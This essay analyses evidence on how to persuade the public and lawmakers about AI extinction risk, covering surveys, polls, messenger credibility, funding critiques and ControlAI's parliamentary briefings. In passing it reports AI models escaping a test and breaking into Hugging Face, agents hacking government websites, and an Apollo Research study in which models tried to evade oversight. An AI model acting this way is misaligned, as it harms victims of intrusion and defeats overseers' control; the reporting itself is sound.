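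About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. Those figures, which a campaigner would naturally quote, make the change look bigger than it was, because respondents chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median could only move by a whole range. In a hypothetical case where 46 of the 89 started at or below the 40–60% range, two people moving from that range to the next would raise the median by 20 points. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 gave the same answer twice.

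| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates the most. All the groups started with similar estimates, so a higher starting point does not explain why the well-informed changed less. They had probably heard the arguments already. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just found the arguments new and convincing might have concluded that they had known little before, which would produce some of the same pattern. The drop in experts' estimates comes from two people.

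The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Individual answers still changed, but those changes are weak evidence of how the talk would affect people who would never have come. Of the 129 people who answered the first survey, 40 have no matching answer from the second, and some of them may have dropped out because the talk did not persuade them.

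There was no control group of similar people who answered the same questions without hearing the talk. Outside events are not much of a worry, since very little else could have changed anyone's mind about AI within an hour. The setting is a bigger worry, because people who have just listened to a speaker can guess which answer he hopes for when they see the same question again. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, and say that anonymity reduces the pressure to give that answer but doesn't remove it. A control audience that heard an equally earnest talk on something else would have shown how much people's answers change when they simply answer the same questions twice.

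The survey is decent evidence that an hour with a well-prepared speaker raises some interested newcomers' estimates of the risk immediately afterwards. Nobody asked the audience again a week or a month later, so we don't know whether the change lasted.

### Written arguments for strangers

AI Impacts tested the effect of showing people a short written argument they had not asked for, which is closer to what most campaigns can afford. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 570 Americans gave their p(doom), read one of eleven arguments, rated it and gave their p(doom) again. AI Impacts calls the survey small and scrappy, and ran it in four rounds because the first results were so confusing.

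In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments. For example, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, AI Impacts' collection of the texts, follows an argument about powerful AI systems with incompatible goals with the objection that it is unclear AI will tend to have bad goals. Of the 40 people in that round, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. If people who changed their estimates were equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 80 tries. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. AI Impacts did not decide at random who would see the counterarguments, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed.

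The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments, but its estimates still went up, probably in part because Soares was there to answer them. Nobody answered the counterarguments in the survey. A commenter on the AI Impacts post suggested following each counterargument with a reply, which would be a good test of this explanation. Either way, testing a message without opposition shows how it performs in conditions that are rare in politics.

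The main round had 500 participants and included no counterarguments. Of the participants, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. The average increase was about 1.3 percentage points. Reporting only that "one in five became more worried" would be accurate but badly misleading.

How participants entered their answers also made a big difference. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range. People using sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People using buttons gave much lower initial estimates. Nathan Young, who worked on the survey, thinks that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. The Harvard survey had only one range below 5%, and its middle option was 40–60%, labelled as roughly a coin flip. If Young is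 right, a scale like that could draw people towards 50%, which is where the Harvard audience started.

AI Impacts included a dummy among the eleven arguments. It was presented, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third worst at raising p(doom) but third best for being "compelling". A commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* pointed out that people may have sensibly rated it as a good argument about music. That is a fair defence of the participants, but it doesn't make the ratings more useful to a campaigner. One participant rated a real argument four out of five but cut their p(doom) from 26% to 0%.

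The argument from expert opinion did worst, although advocates use it often. Its text gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction, while participants' own estimates had started at a median of 11% and a mean of 24%. Many participants may have lowered their estimates because they learned that experts were less worried than them. An organisation may still have to mention the 5% for the sake of honesty, but it should not expect the figure to alarm people.

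### Longer reading and imagined experience

People may need to read more than a paragraph before their views change. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI systems as "thinking" and "deciding" affects readers' views, and found little or no immediate effect. To check that a text could change anyone's views in one sitting, they also gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks, including a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

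These readers ended up with a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less trust in safety tests. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change. The factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety tests. The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers had changed their views about humans losing control of AI, the question that safety advocates care about most.

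The finding about society is more solid because participants answered the same question before and after. For safety tests and loss of control, Hou and colleagues used different questions each time to avoid repetition. If the second set was easier to agree with, opinions would seem to change when they had not, and a harder set could hide a real change. Hou and colleagues also tested only whether the Doomsday readers' opinions had changed, not whether they had changed more than those of the 718 people who read neutral texts about AI. They have published the data, so someone could still make that comparison.

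*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is better designed, though it is not about AI risk. Participants spent several minutes writing a story about how a policy failure would affect their own lives, while an AI system suggested the next words. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, and the other, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and used two control groups. One read an expert's story on the same general subject. The other used the same system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity, to test whether the writing activity itself has an effect.

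In both experiments, the personal stories made the danger feel closer than either control did. Their effect on policy views was less consistent. Compared with irrelevant writing, they raised support for satellite security by 0.67 standard deviations, a large effect, but raised support for science funding by only 0.10, which could easily be chance. The second experiment also used more sensitive questions about policy, so the topic may not explain the whole difference. These results give safety advocates reason to doubt that people would demand action on extinction if only they could picture it. A vivid message might make the danger feel real without changing people's views on regulation.

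### What polls leave out

Polls regularly show that large majorities want rules for AI, but they are harder to interpret than they seem because support for a policy can depend heavily on the alternative offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an AI Policy Institute (AIPI) poll of 1,007 likely voters, conducted on 10 and 11 June 2026. This happened in several questions that made people choose between two policies.

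| Policy | Alternative offered | Chose the policy | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| The same ban | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| The same ban | Data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

A group that wants a halt could accurately quote the 63%, and its opponents the 21%. AIPI thinks, sensibly, that the 63% were rejecting a lack of regulation more than they were asking for a ban.

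Questions that offered no alternative produced even bigger majorities. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch. The 82% is hard to reconcile with the 21% unless many people agree to a restriction in principle but choose a milder option when one is offered. People also tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them, and neither statement mentioned a drawback.

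AIPI, which argues for regulation, wrote the questions. As AIPI describes it, the no-regulation option made users responsible for any illegal activity, which is probably not how opponents of regulation would put their case. AIPI's preference also shows in how it presented the results. It headed one chart with the claim that every oversight measure it tested had more than 65% support among Republicans, but its own figures show 61% for government-led standards and 49% for coordinating standards with allies. The 49% should worry anyone whose plan depends on an international agreement. To its credit, AIPI published the wording of every question and prominently reported the 21%, which is awkward for the more radical groups.

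Independent pollsters have since found similar majorities. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an October survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control. So AIPI did not create that majority by slanting its questions. About as many people wanted the government to protect workers, and 64% thought AI was developing too fast.

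But these surveys asked about AI by itself, so they provide little evidence of how much it matters to people compared with other issues. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published the same day as the AP-NORC results, 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, against 84% for the economy. AI came 11th of 16 issues. Even this may overstate its importance, since respondents could call any number of issues very important. By contrast, Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports that 81% of voters consider it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI. A campaigner who shows a politician the 81% without the 44% may lead them to overestimate how much AI will affect votes.

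### Whether AI became a bigger issue in 2026

The January ranking in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) showed that the salience of AI was low. In late February, Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026) asked people to name the most important political issue in their own words. Jeffrey Epstein got 2% and the climate 1%, but AI did not get a category. An open question is a hard but useful test of salience because it doesn't prompt people to think of AI. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff what would matter most to voters in the midterms, and only 6% put AI or data centres in their top three.

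By August, politicians were behaving differently. World Journal's *選民對AI焦慮成候選人聚焦政見 關注度勝以色列、種族主義* reports in Chinese on a *Washington Post* analysis of 1,200 campaign websites. According to the report, AI had come up in nearly 40% of races, and candidates gave it more attention than Israel or racism. Kyle Kondik, an election analyst, said AI had gone from something nobody cared about to being everywhere.

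It is harder to show that voters changed as much. AI was about three quarters of the way down Blue Rose Research's list of issues in January and about two thirds of the way down Pew's in October, but the lists contained different issues, so the difference is not evidence of a rise. A better comparison uses the same question twice. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of American workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%, but this measures worry about work, not how AI ranks against other issues.

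The evidence suggests that AI's salience rose in 2026, certainly among politicians and probably among voters, but it doesn't show by how much. Much of the rise seems to be about jobs, electricity bills and data centres. Pew found that 61% of voters dislike leaders who support building data centres near them, and someone can feel strongly about that without having thought about extinction. An organisation that takes credit for the trend also has to explain why its work mattered more than the Hugging Face break-in or a year of better AI models.

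### A test the message could fail

An organisation can learn much more about its message from an experiment with what the Harvard survey lacked: a control group, a delayed follow-up, a measure of what people do, and a criterion for failure set in advance.

A study could recruit adults from an ordinary survey panel and ask about AI among a dozen other issues, so that the purpose is not obvious. A week later, a computer would randomly assign each person to read either the real message or a dummy like the one about music, both with the same introduction. If the real message persuades no more people than the dummy, its reasoning is not what persuades them. A third group could read the message followed by the best available rebuttal.

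Four weeks later, the organisation would ask everyone the original questions again and offer them an easy way to write to their representative about AI. It should count the messages they send, because many people who say they would write never do. It should also check how many people dropped out of each group. If the message led sceptics to drop out, the answers from those who stayed would make it look more persuasive than it was.

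The sample has to be large, because few people write to politicians. Suppose that 4% of those who read the dummy would write, and that the organisation hopes its message raises this to 7%. It would need about 900 people in each group at the follow-up, or roughly 1,300 at the start if 30% drop out. Before collecting any data, it could publish a commitment like this:

> We will stop using our message if, four weeks after reading it, people are not at least two percentage points more likely to write to their representative than people who read the dummy message. We will do this however convincing they said our message was.

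With 900 people in each group, a useless message would pass this test less than 2% of the time, and one that really added three points would pass about 82% of the time. Without a written rule, staff who have spent months on a message will be tempted to search the results for belief, confidence, priorities and every age group until they find an increase.

A smaller organisation can run a cheaper version at a public talk. If more people register than the hall can hold, it can assign the seats by lottery and survey both the winners and the losers a month later. All of them wanted to come, so the result applies only to people interested in the subject, but the difference between the two groups will be due to the talk.

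People may also change their beliefs without acting on them. If their estimates of the risk rise and stay up but nobody writes, the message has persuaded them, and the organisation should reconsider what it is asking them to do.

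## Choosing who speaks and answering questions about motive

Few legislators or voters can check for themselves whether people would lose control of a superintelligence. They can more easily judge whether the person telling them so knows the subject and has something to gain. People decide whether to trust doctors and engineers in the same way, which usually serves them well but can mislead them. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes an experiment by Hoogeveen and colleagues in which 10,195 people in 24 countries rated obscure, meaningless statements as more credible when they supposedly came from a scientist than when they supposedly came from a spiritual guru. The choice of speaker can therefore lead people to believe a weak argument or doubt a strong one.

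### ControlAI's two openings

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, recommends against simply telling British parliamentarians that AI poses an extinction risk. A parliamentarian will probably ask "How so?", and the adviser then has to prove the claim. García Martínez admits to lacking the authority to do that alone, and thinks that talk of AI escaping its makers sounds abrupt to someone who hasn't heard the background.

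García Martínez recommends opening with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. The adviser hands over the list of signatories, explains who Hinton and Bengio are, and points out the heads of the big AI companies. Some parliamentarians notice Bill Gates's name on their own. Others are surprised, even uncomfortable, that the people building the technology signed. García Martínez tells them about having the same reaction and wondering what was driving the concern, which leads into the explanation.

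The parliamentarian now wants to know why the signatories are worried, and an unknown adviser can answer that more easily than "Why should I believe you?" García Martínez bases this advice on experience and does not compare the results of meetings that opened in different ways. The approach may also depend on having someone in the room to explain. Trippenbach and colleagues found little strong evidence that warnings from authority figures had raised interest among the wider public.

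### What a list of names can establish

An opponent can cite experts who disagree, such as LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. A listener who trusts winners of that award still can't tell which of them to believe.

The list still shows that credible people share the worry, but not how common it is, because it leaves out everyone who declined to sign. Only a survey can measure that. The signatories also have different kinds of authority. Hinton and Bengio understand how neural networks learn, which is more relevant to whether developers can control them than to whether a hostile system could make a pathogen. Gates is on the list more as a famous name than as an AI researcher. The categories also overlap. Demis Hassabis, for example, runs Google DeepMind and won a Nobel Prize in 2024, so he counts as both a company head and a laureate.

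The statement names no policy, so an adviser who moves from the list of signatories to ControlAI's request for a ban should say that the signatories did not endorse one by signing. In a more recent survey, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*), which is closer to endorsing a ban but is not support for a permanent one.

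An adviser who cites the list of signatories could add, "Other leading scientists think these people are wrong, including one who shared the Turing Award with two of them. I'd like to explain why I find the signatories more convincing." This makes the list a little less impressive, but the parliamentarian will not feel misled when they later hear LeCun's view.

### Which speakers people trust

The heads of AI companies know the most about their own systems, but they also have the most obvious stake in the subject. In focus groups run by Engagious, warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei convinced liberals more than conservatives. The script used all three men together, so the result does not show whether conservatives objected to one of them, to AI companies or to arguments from authority in general. Replacing the executives with professors might not help. A University of Wisconsin–Madison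 (2026) survey of 2,519 American adults found that AI itself was not a polarised issue, but that Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

People can believe a warning without trusting the person who gives it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) found something similar in the spring, when 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers to open questions. Musk's warnings about AI made an impression on many of them, but most did not trust him to manage the risk. Several pointed out, unprompted, that he was building what he warned about. An advocate can quote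 a company head as a witness to the danger, but would be unwise to present that person as the one to manage it.

Academics do better when pollsters ask people directly whom they trust. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published, people most trusted university AI researchers and international bodies for guidance on AI safety. But one in five trusted nobody, including 29% of conservatives and 30% of people very concerned about AI's long-term impact. So some of the people most open to the advocates' message are especially reluctant to trust any messenger. The survey asked only whom people trusted, and they may not know whose words would change their minds.

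Departing employees have inside knowledge and have often given something up to speak, but their seniority has little to do with how widely their warnings spread. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares three resignation posts. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about 1 million in 48 hours. Coxon's drew more than 100 million within days, although more senior people had already said the same. Lichtenberg attributes the reach of Coxon's post to a public that was already angry about data centres, and perhaps also to an "availability cascade", in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible. A cascade can spread true or false warnings, so view counts don't show whether a speaker is right.

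Employees who resign over AI risk are also a biased sample, since those who see no danger have no reason to resign over it. Opponents will examine the work history of anyone who resigns. Stauffer (2026), in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, reported that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only six weeks, after nearly three years at OpenAI. An advocate who introduces him as a former Anthropic researcher, without mentioning OpenAI, makes him seem less experienced than he was.

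Campaigners can explain what they want from a law, but people expect them to sound alarmed. A speaker from outside the technology world may get a friendlier hearing. Blaze Media's *AI’s PR is in the toilet* (2026) cites an NBC News survey of registered voters in which Pope Leo had a net favourability of +34 and AI had −20. People who like the Pope may still not trust his views on computers, and on technical questions he would have to rely on the experts whom some listeners distrust. But he would need no technical authority to argue that a few companies have no right to risk everyone's lives.

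Most of this evidence measures trust in people and institutions, or reactions to a single script. A better test would give people the same warning from different sources. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) contains the data from such an experiment with 635 Chinese adults, which varied whether a description of an AI risk came from scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI. Advocates elsewhere would need to repeat the experiment, since trust in governments and companies varies so much between countries.

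### The charge that doom is good for business

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that their most advanced models were dangerous and needed independent testing before release. In an analysis published in the Los Angeles Times, the Associated Press asked what they stood to gain. Both companies wanted to raise money, and the midterm elections were approaching. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought the leading companies were using safety to present themselves as the safest bet for investors and suppliers, building a "moat" against smaller competitors. The companies were promising to set the terms of their own audits and choose the auditors. Conrad Stosz, who used to run the US government's centre for testing AI models, noted that the companies were not asking for more oversight from that centre.

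In the left-leaning American Prospect, Wimbish and Dayen's *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (2026) goes further, suggesting that Anthropic and OpenAI spend money so quickly that a slowdown might suit their finances. Amodei had proposed letting the biggest firms coordinate on slowing down, and Wimbish and Dayen saw signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already forming a cartel by setting up their own standards body. From the right, The Daily Wire accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants to control its regulators and use them to eliminate its competitors. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) points out that portraying AI as dangerous also helps with fundraising, because it supports the idea that only a few companies can build it safely.

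García Martínez calls the suspicion of hype "a fair concern" and answers it by pointing to other people. Bengio and Hinton have also raised the alarm, and Hinton left Google to speak about the risks. Some employees were willing to forfeit millions of dollars in shares. An advocate could add that MIRI began working on the danger about two decades before Anthropic or OpenAI planned to sell shares to the public. Frightening people also carries a risk for the companies, since Axios calls it "a scary pitch to consumers". In September, Altman said that safety concerns would keep OpenAI from going public in 2026, which would be strange if he had raised those concerns to prepare for a sale. A sceptic could reply that a company with weak finances has other reasons to wait.

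These are good answers to the claim that the fear is fake, but they do not answer the charge of regulatory capture, because an executive can sincerely fear AI and still prefer rules that hurt competitors more. Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years, which is consistent with both sincere fear and self-interest. Advocates can answer the charge better through the policies they ask for. If they want the government to choose the auditors, they are siding with Stosz against the companies, and the charge is much weaker against them.

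### The charge that a few donors built the movement

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in key congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, got most of its money from Moskovitz. Politico said the wider network was urging policymakers to put an AI apocalypse at the top of their agenda, and that this could crowd out other worries and benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) described the influence as covert.

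David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, turned this into a much larger accusation in November 2025. According to Fortune (2025), he blamed the public's distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", whose funders included Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A month earlier, Sacks and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had separately suggested that some safety groups were secretly serving themselves or billionaires. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, reports that the groups called this an attempt to intimidate critics, which may be true but does not answer the question of who funds them.

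The Daily Wire reports that officers of three advocacy groups shared Coxon's resignation post within 15 minutes. All three groups, or their affiliates, had received grants from Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype and an investor in Anthropic. The grants were more than $2.5 million for the AI Futures Project since 2024, $2 million for the AI Policy Institute and $516,000 for Encode AI. The Daily Wire concludes that Coxon was acting together with people who had a financial stake in Anthropic.

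The critics are right that a handful of rich people have paid for much of the movement and that some of them own part of an AI company, which is relevant to anyone weighing the movement's claims. The claim that these donors created the public's distrust is much less plausible. The Seismic Foundation found that after a decade of their spending, people still ranked existential risk last among their worries about AI. Lichtenberg reports that opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March 2026, and people have their own reasons to worry about electricity bills.

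The theory about Coxon's post also has a problem, because the post accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told the Associated Press that he had advised Coxon before the resignation. His colleagues may well have known the post was coming, which could explain why the groups shared it so quickly. That suggests some coordination among advocates, but not that Anthropic arranged it.

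The policies the donors are paying for also matter. An investor in Anthropic could profit from expensive rules that keep smaller rivals out, but would lose heavily from a worldwide halt. Moskovitz, who also invested early in Anthropic, is a major donor to MIRI, which wants such a halt. Protecting his investment therefore seems an unlikely motive for those donations. This defence is weaker for a group that asks only for tests and paperwork, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones.

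### The charge that advocates are too close to the laboratories

Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that advocates are not raising the alarm to help AI companies, but that many may be "too cozy" with them and too reluctant to propose solutions that would hurt them. Someone whose friends work at Anthropic, or who hopes to work there, may find it more natural to recommend better testing than a halt, even if no donor tells them to.

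People who warn of extinction have long had ties to the leading AI companies. Salon (2024) published a critic's argument that they had helped to found these companies, given them early funding and popularised the idea of AGI, and that the movement had therefore helped to start the race it now wants to stop. Many of those involved would say that somebody was going to build AGI and that it was better to have careful people among the builders. Anthropic's founders promised to be more safety-conscious than their rivals. Close contact is also useful to moderates such as Shlegeris, who need people inside the companies to listen to them.

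Kokotajlo already accepts that the advocates mean well, so their sincerity doesn't settle whether closeness to AI companies has softened what they ask for. This is hard to tell from outside, since a group may ask for modest measures because it likes the companies or because it thinks a halt is impossible. A researcher could compare the proposals of groups with and without financial ties to AI companies, but any difference may arise partly because the companies are more willing to form ties with groups that were already moderate.

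### What a motive does and does not show

Knowing a speaker's motive helps a listener judge whether the speaker believes the warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that an executive privately fears extinction. If 80% of executives who fear it would warn the public, and 60% of those who don't would do so because it benefits them, a warning raises the chance that this executive is sincere to only 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. Suppose the listener also gives a researcher a 50% chance of fearing extinction, and the researcher then resigns and gives up valuable shares. If 10% of researchers who fear extinction would do that and only 1% of the others would, the chance that this researcher is sincere rises to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or 91%.

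That 91% is the chance that the researcher is afraid, not the chance that AI will kill everyone. Neither fear nor greed determines whether someone is right about the risk. Whether anyone knows how to make a superintelligence do what people intend depends on the state of the research, regardless of who describes it or what they own.

But a lawmaker who cannot assess the research has to rely on testimony, and can reasonably ask who is paying the witnesses. An advocate does better to answer that question than to dismiss it as a personal attack, and can then offer evidence that depends less on trust. Engagious, for example, used the Hugging Face break-in in place of the executives' warnings. In September, Transluce, a laboratory that evaluates AI systems, revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites. Neither incident shows that extinction is likely, but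 people can take both seriously without trusting an executive's sincerity.

### Answering in practice

Organisations can disclose their donors, and their donors' investments, before anyone asks. This will not stop the attacks, since the grant figures in The Daily Wire came from the websites of the groups and of the fund that advises Tallinn. But disclosure makes it harder for critics to claim that they have exposed a secret.

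They can also criticise particular decisions by companies their donors have invested in, and name those companies. Criticising OpenAI does little to show that a group Tallinn funds is independent, because he has invested in OpenAI's rival, Anthropic. Supporting a rule that would cost Anthropic money is more convincing.

When communicators quote people who made sacrifices to speak, they should check what those people gave up. The Daily Wire says that Coxon's Anthropic shares reportedly will not vest, but that nobody knows how much of OpenAI he still owns. Some evidence suggests that sacrifices impress people. Slingshot Strategies told respondents that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had blacklisted the company. People in both parties praised Anthropic, and some took the blacklisting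 as proof that it was right. But the question was about war and surveillance, and giving up a contract over those may not make a company more believable about extinction.

There is even less evidence that disclosure helps, and disclosure could backfire by raising a doubt the listener did not have. An organisation could test this by adding a sentence about its donors to a random half of its letters to legislators and comparing the number of replies to each half.

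Asked who pays for its work, a group with the donors described here might say:

> Most of our money comes from two people who got rich in technology and invested early in Anthropic. You should bear that in mind. We want the government to choose who tests the most powerful models, including Anthropic's, and to be able to block their release. You don't have to take our word or the companies' for the danger. Here is an outside laboratory's account of what OpenAI's agents did this year, and an article by a scientist who thinks we are wrong about where this leads.

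The group can say this only if its proposals really would bind Anthropic. If they would not, Kokotajlo's criticism probably applies to it.

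## Briefing lawmakers

Lawmakers who agree to a briefing on extinction risk will probably know little about AI and give the speaker less than an hour. ControlAI has built its British campaign around such meetings. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

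García Martínez estimated that 80–85% of these lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot for simple tasks such as drafting a speech. Their offices could not make up for this, because an MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff at all. Several MPs said that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that they were glad to hear from someone about the risks.

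### From a cold email to a request

García Martínez's advice amounts to the following procedure.

1. Write to lawmakers who have never heard of you. García Martínez began by looking for parliamentarians with an interest in AI, but this was slow, and more strangers accepted a 45-minute briefing than expected. Silence usually means a full inbox, so it is worth writing again, politely, several times. Nobody got angry, and some people were grateful for the reminder.
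2. Look up the lawmaker's record. Hansard, the official transcript of the British Parliament, lets anyone search what a member has said about AI.
3. Start from what the listener already knows. An adviser should replace terms such as "frontier systems" with plain descriptions, and should explain how developers make AI before claiming that an AI system might deceive them.
4. Compare AI with other dangerous industries, where companies have to demonstrate safety before they go ahead.
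5. Leave the lawmaker with one or two points to repeat. Colleagues and constituents will ask a supporter for reasons, and a lawmaker who can't remember the argument will avoid the subject.
6. Make a specific request, such as signing a public statement.
7. Ask which colleagues might be interested, and for an introduction to any who are hard to reach.

García Martínez keeps about 80% of the pitch the same in every meeting and experiments with the rest. Meetings with staff are the best place to try new arguments, because staff ask more questions than their bosses and are more candid about what they didn't understand. During a briefing, García Martínez watches for when a parliamentarian writes something down.

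The comparison with other industries is the most logical part of the pitch. High-risk industries have to meet strict safety standards, and AI is a high-risk industry, so it should have to meet them too. Engineers must show that a bridge can bear several times its expected load, and drug companies must run trials before they sell a medicine. Most parliamentarians follow this argument easily, though García Martínez warns that they may start discussing bridges instead of AI.

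An adviser who compares AI rules to those for bridges and medicines should be ready for two weaknesses in the comparison. Engineers know how to test a bridge, but nobody has an accepted test for whether people could control a superintelligence. Requiring developers to pass one therefore amounts to a ban, and a sharp listener will notice. The second weakness is that medicines do most of their damage after they go on sale, while AI can do damage before release. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late.

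For the points to repeat, García Martínez suggests "AI is grown, not built", a phrase from *The Compendium*, which Leahy co-wrote. Engineers do not write a modern system's abilities line by line. They feed large amounts of data into a neural network, a program loosely inspired by the brain, and the abilities develop during training. The phrase is easy to remember and mostly fair, but a lawmaker who takes it to mean that nobody designs these systems will sound foolish in front of an engineer. A short version for a meeting in late 2026 could be:

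> Engineers don't write an AI system's abilities line by line. They train it and then test what it can do. This summer, one company's models escaped a test and broke into another company's computers. Nobody may open a bridge or sell a medicine without showing that it is safe. We fear that people could permanently lose control of a much more capable system, and that everyone could die. Many scientists share that fear, though others find it far-fetched. Would you sign this statement asking the government for binding rules on the most powerful systems?

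### What "one in three" means

García Martínez notes that parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time, so ControlAI judges its briefings by what lawmakers do afterwards. One in three of the lawmakers it had met agreed to support its campaign publicly, although people had told ControlAI at the outset that no lawmaker would ever back wording as strong as the campaign's.

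*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) quotes the full statement, which opens by citing the 2023 extinction statement. Signatories then declare that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should introduce the binding regulation it has promised. They therefore endorse a claim about security and a request for regulation, though not for a ban, but they only acknowledge what others have said about extinction.

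The reference to a promise probably made it easier for MPs to sign. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that the government had not introduced a bill more than a year later. Labour MPs could sign without departing from party policy, and opposition MPs could sign to embarrass the government.

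The one-in-three figure also covers only people who agreed to a meeting, and they were presumably more curious about AI than those who ignored the emails. About 25 of the 70 were MPs, roughly 4% of the House of Commons. If MPs signed at the same rate as the others, about eight had done so by May 2025, or just over 1% of the House. The campaign also reported the one-in-three figure itself, although the supporters' names are public and anyone can count them.

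A signature does not show that the briefing changed a lawmaker's mind, since the lawmaker may already have been worried about AI. ControlAI could test whether its briefings have an effect by contacting a random half of lawmakers first, then searching Hansard to see whether that half had raised superintelligence more often than the rest. The comparison would include everyone in the first half, even those who declined a meeting.

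### Common objections

A staff member told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Many parliamentarians had similar experiences, and it is hard to fear a technology that has only been mildly annoying. García Martínez jokes that one robot doing a backflip is more persuasive than any polished pitch, and recommends using real examples of worrying AI behaviour. In 2025 the main example was a study by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Its researchers gave models a goal, let them discover that their operators planned to get in the way, and found that some tried to evade oversight. A sceptic could dismiss that study as an artificial test more easily than the Hugging Face break-in, which had a real victim.

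Other lawmakers were defeatist. They asked how governments could manage something as powerful as AI if they cannot even remove videos of suicides from the internet. García Martínez agrees with them but argues that this is a reason to act now, because nobody can uninvent a technology after its release. That explains the urgency but doesn't address their doubt about whether governments are competent. It would help to add that a regulator would have far fewer places to inspect, because only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, while millions of people post videos.

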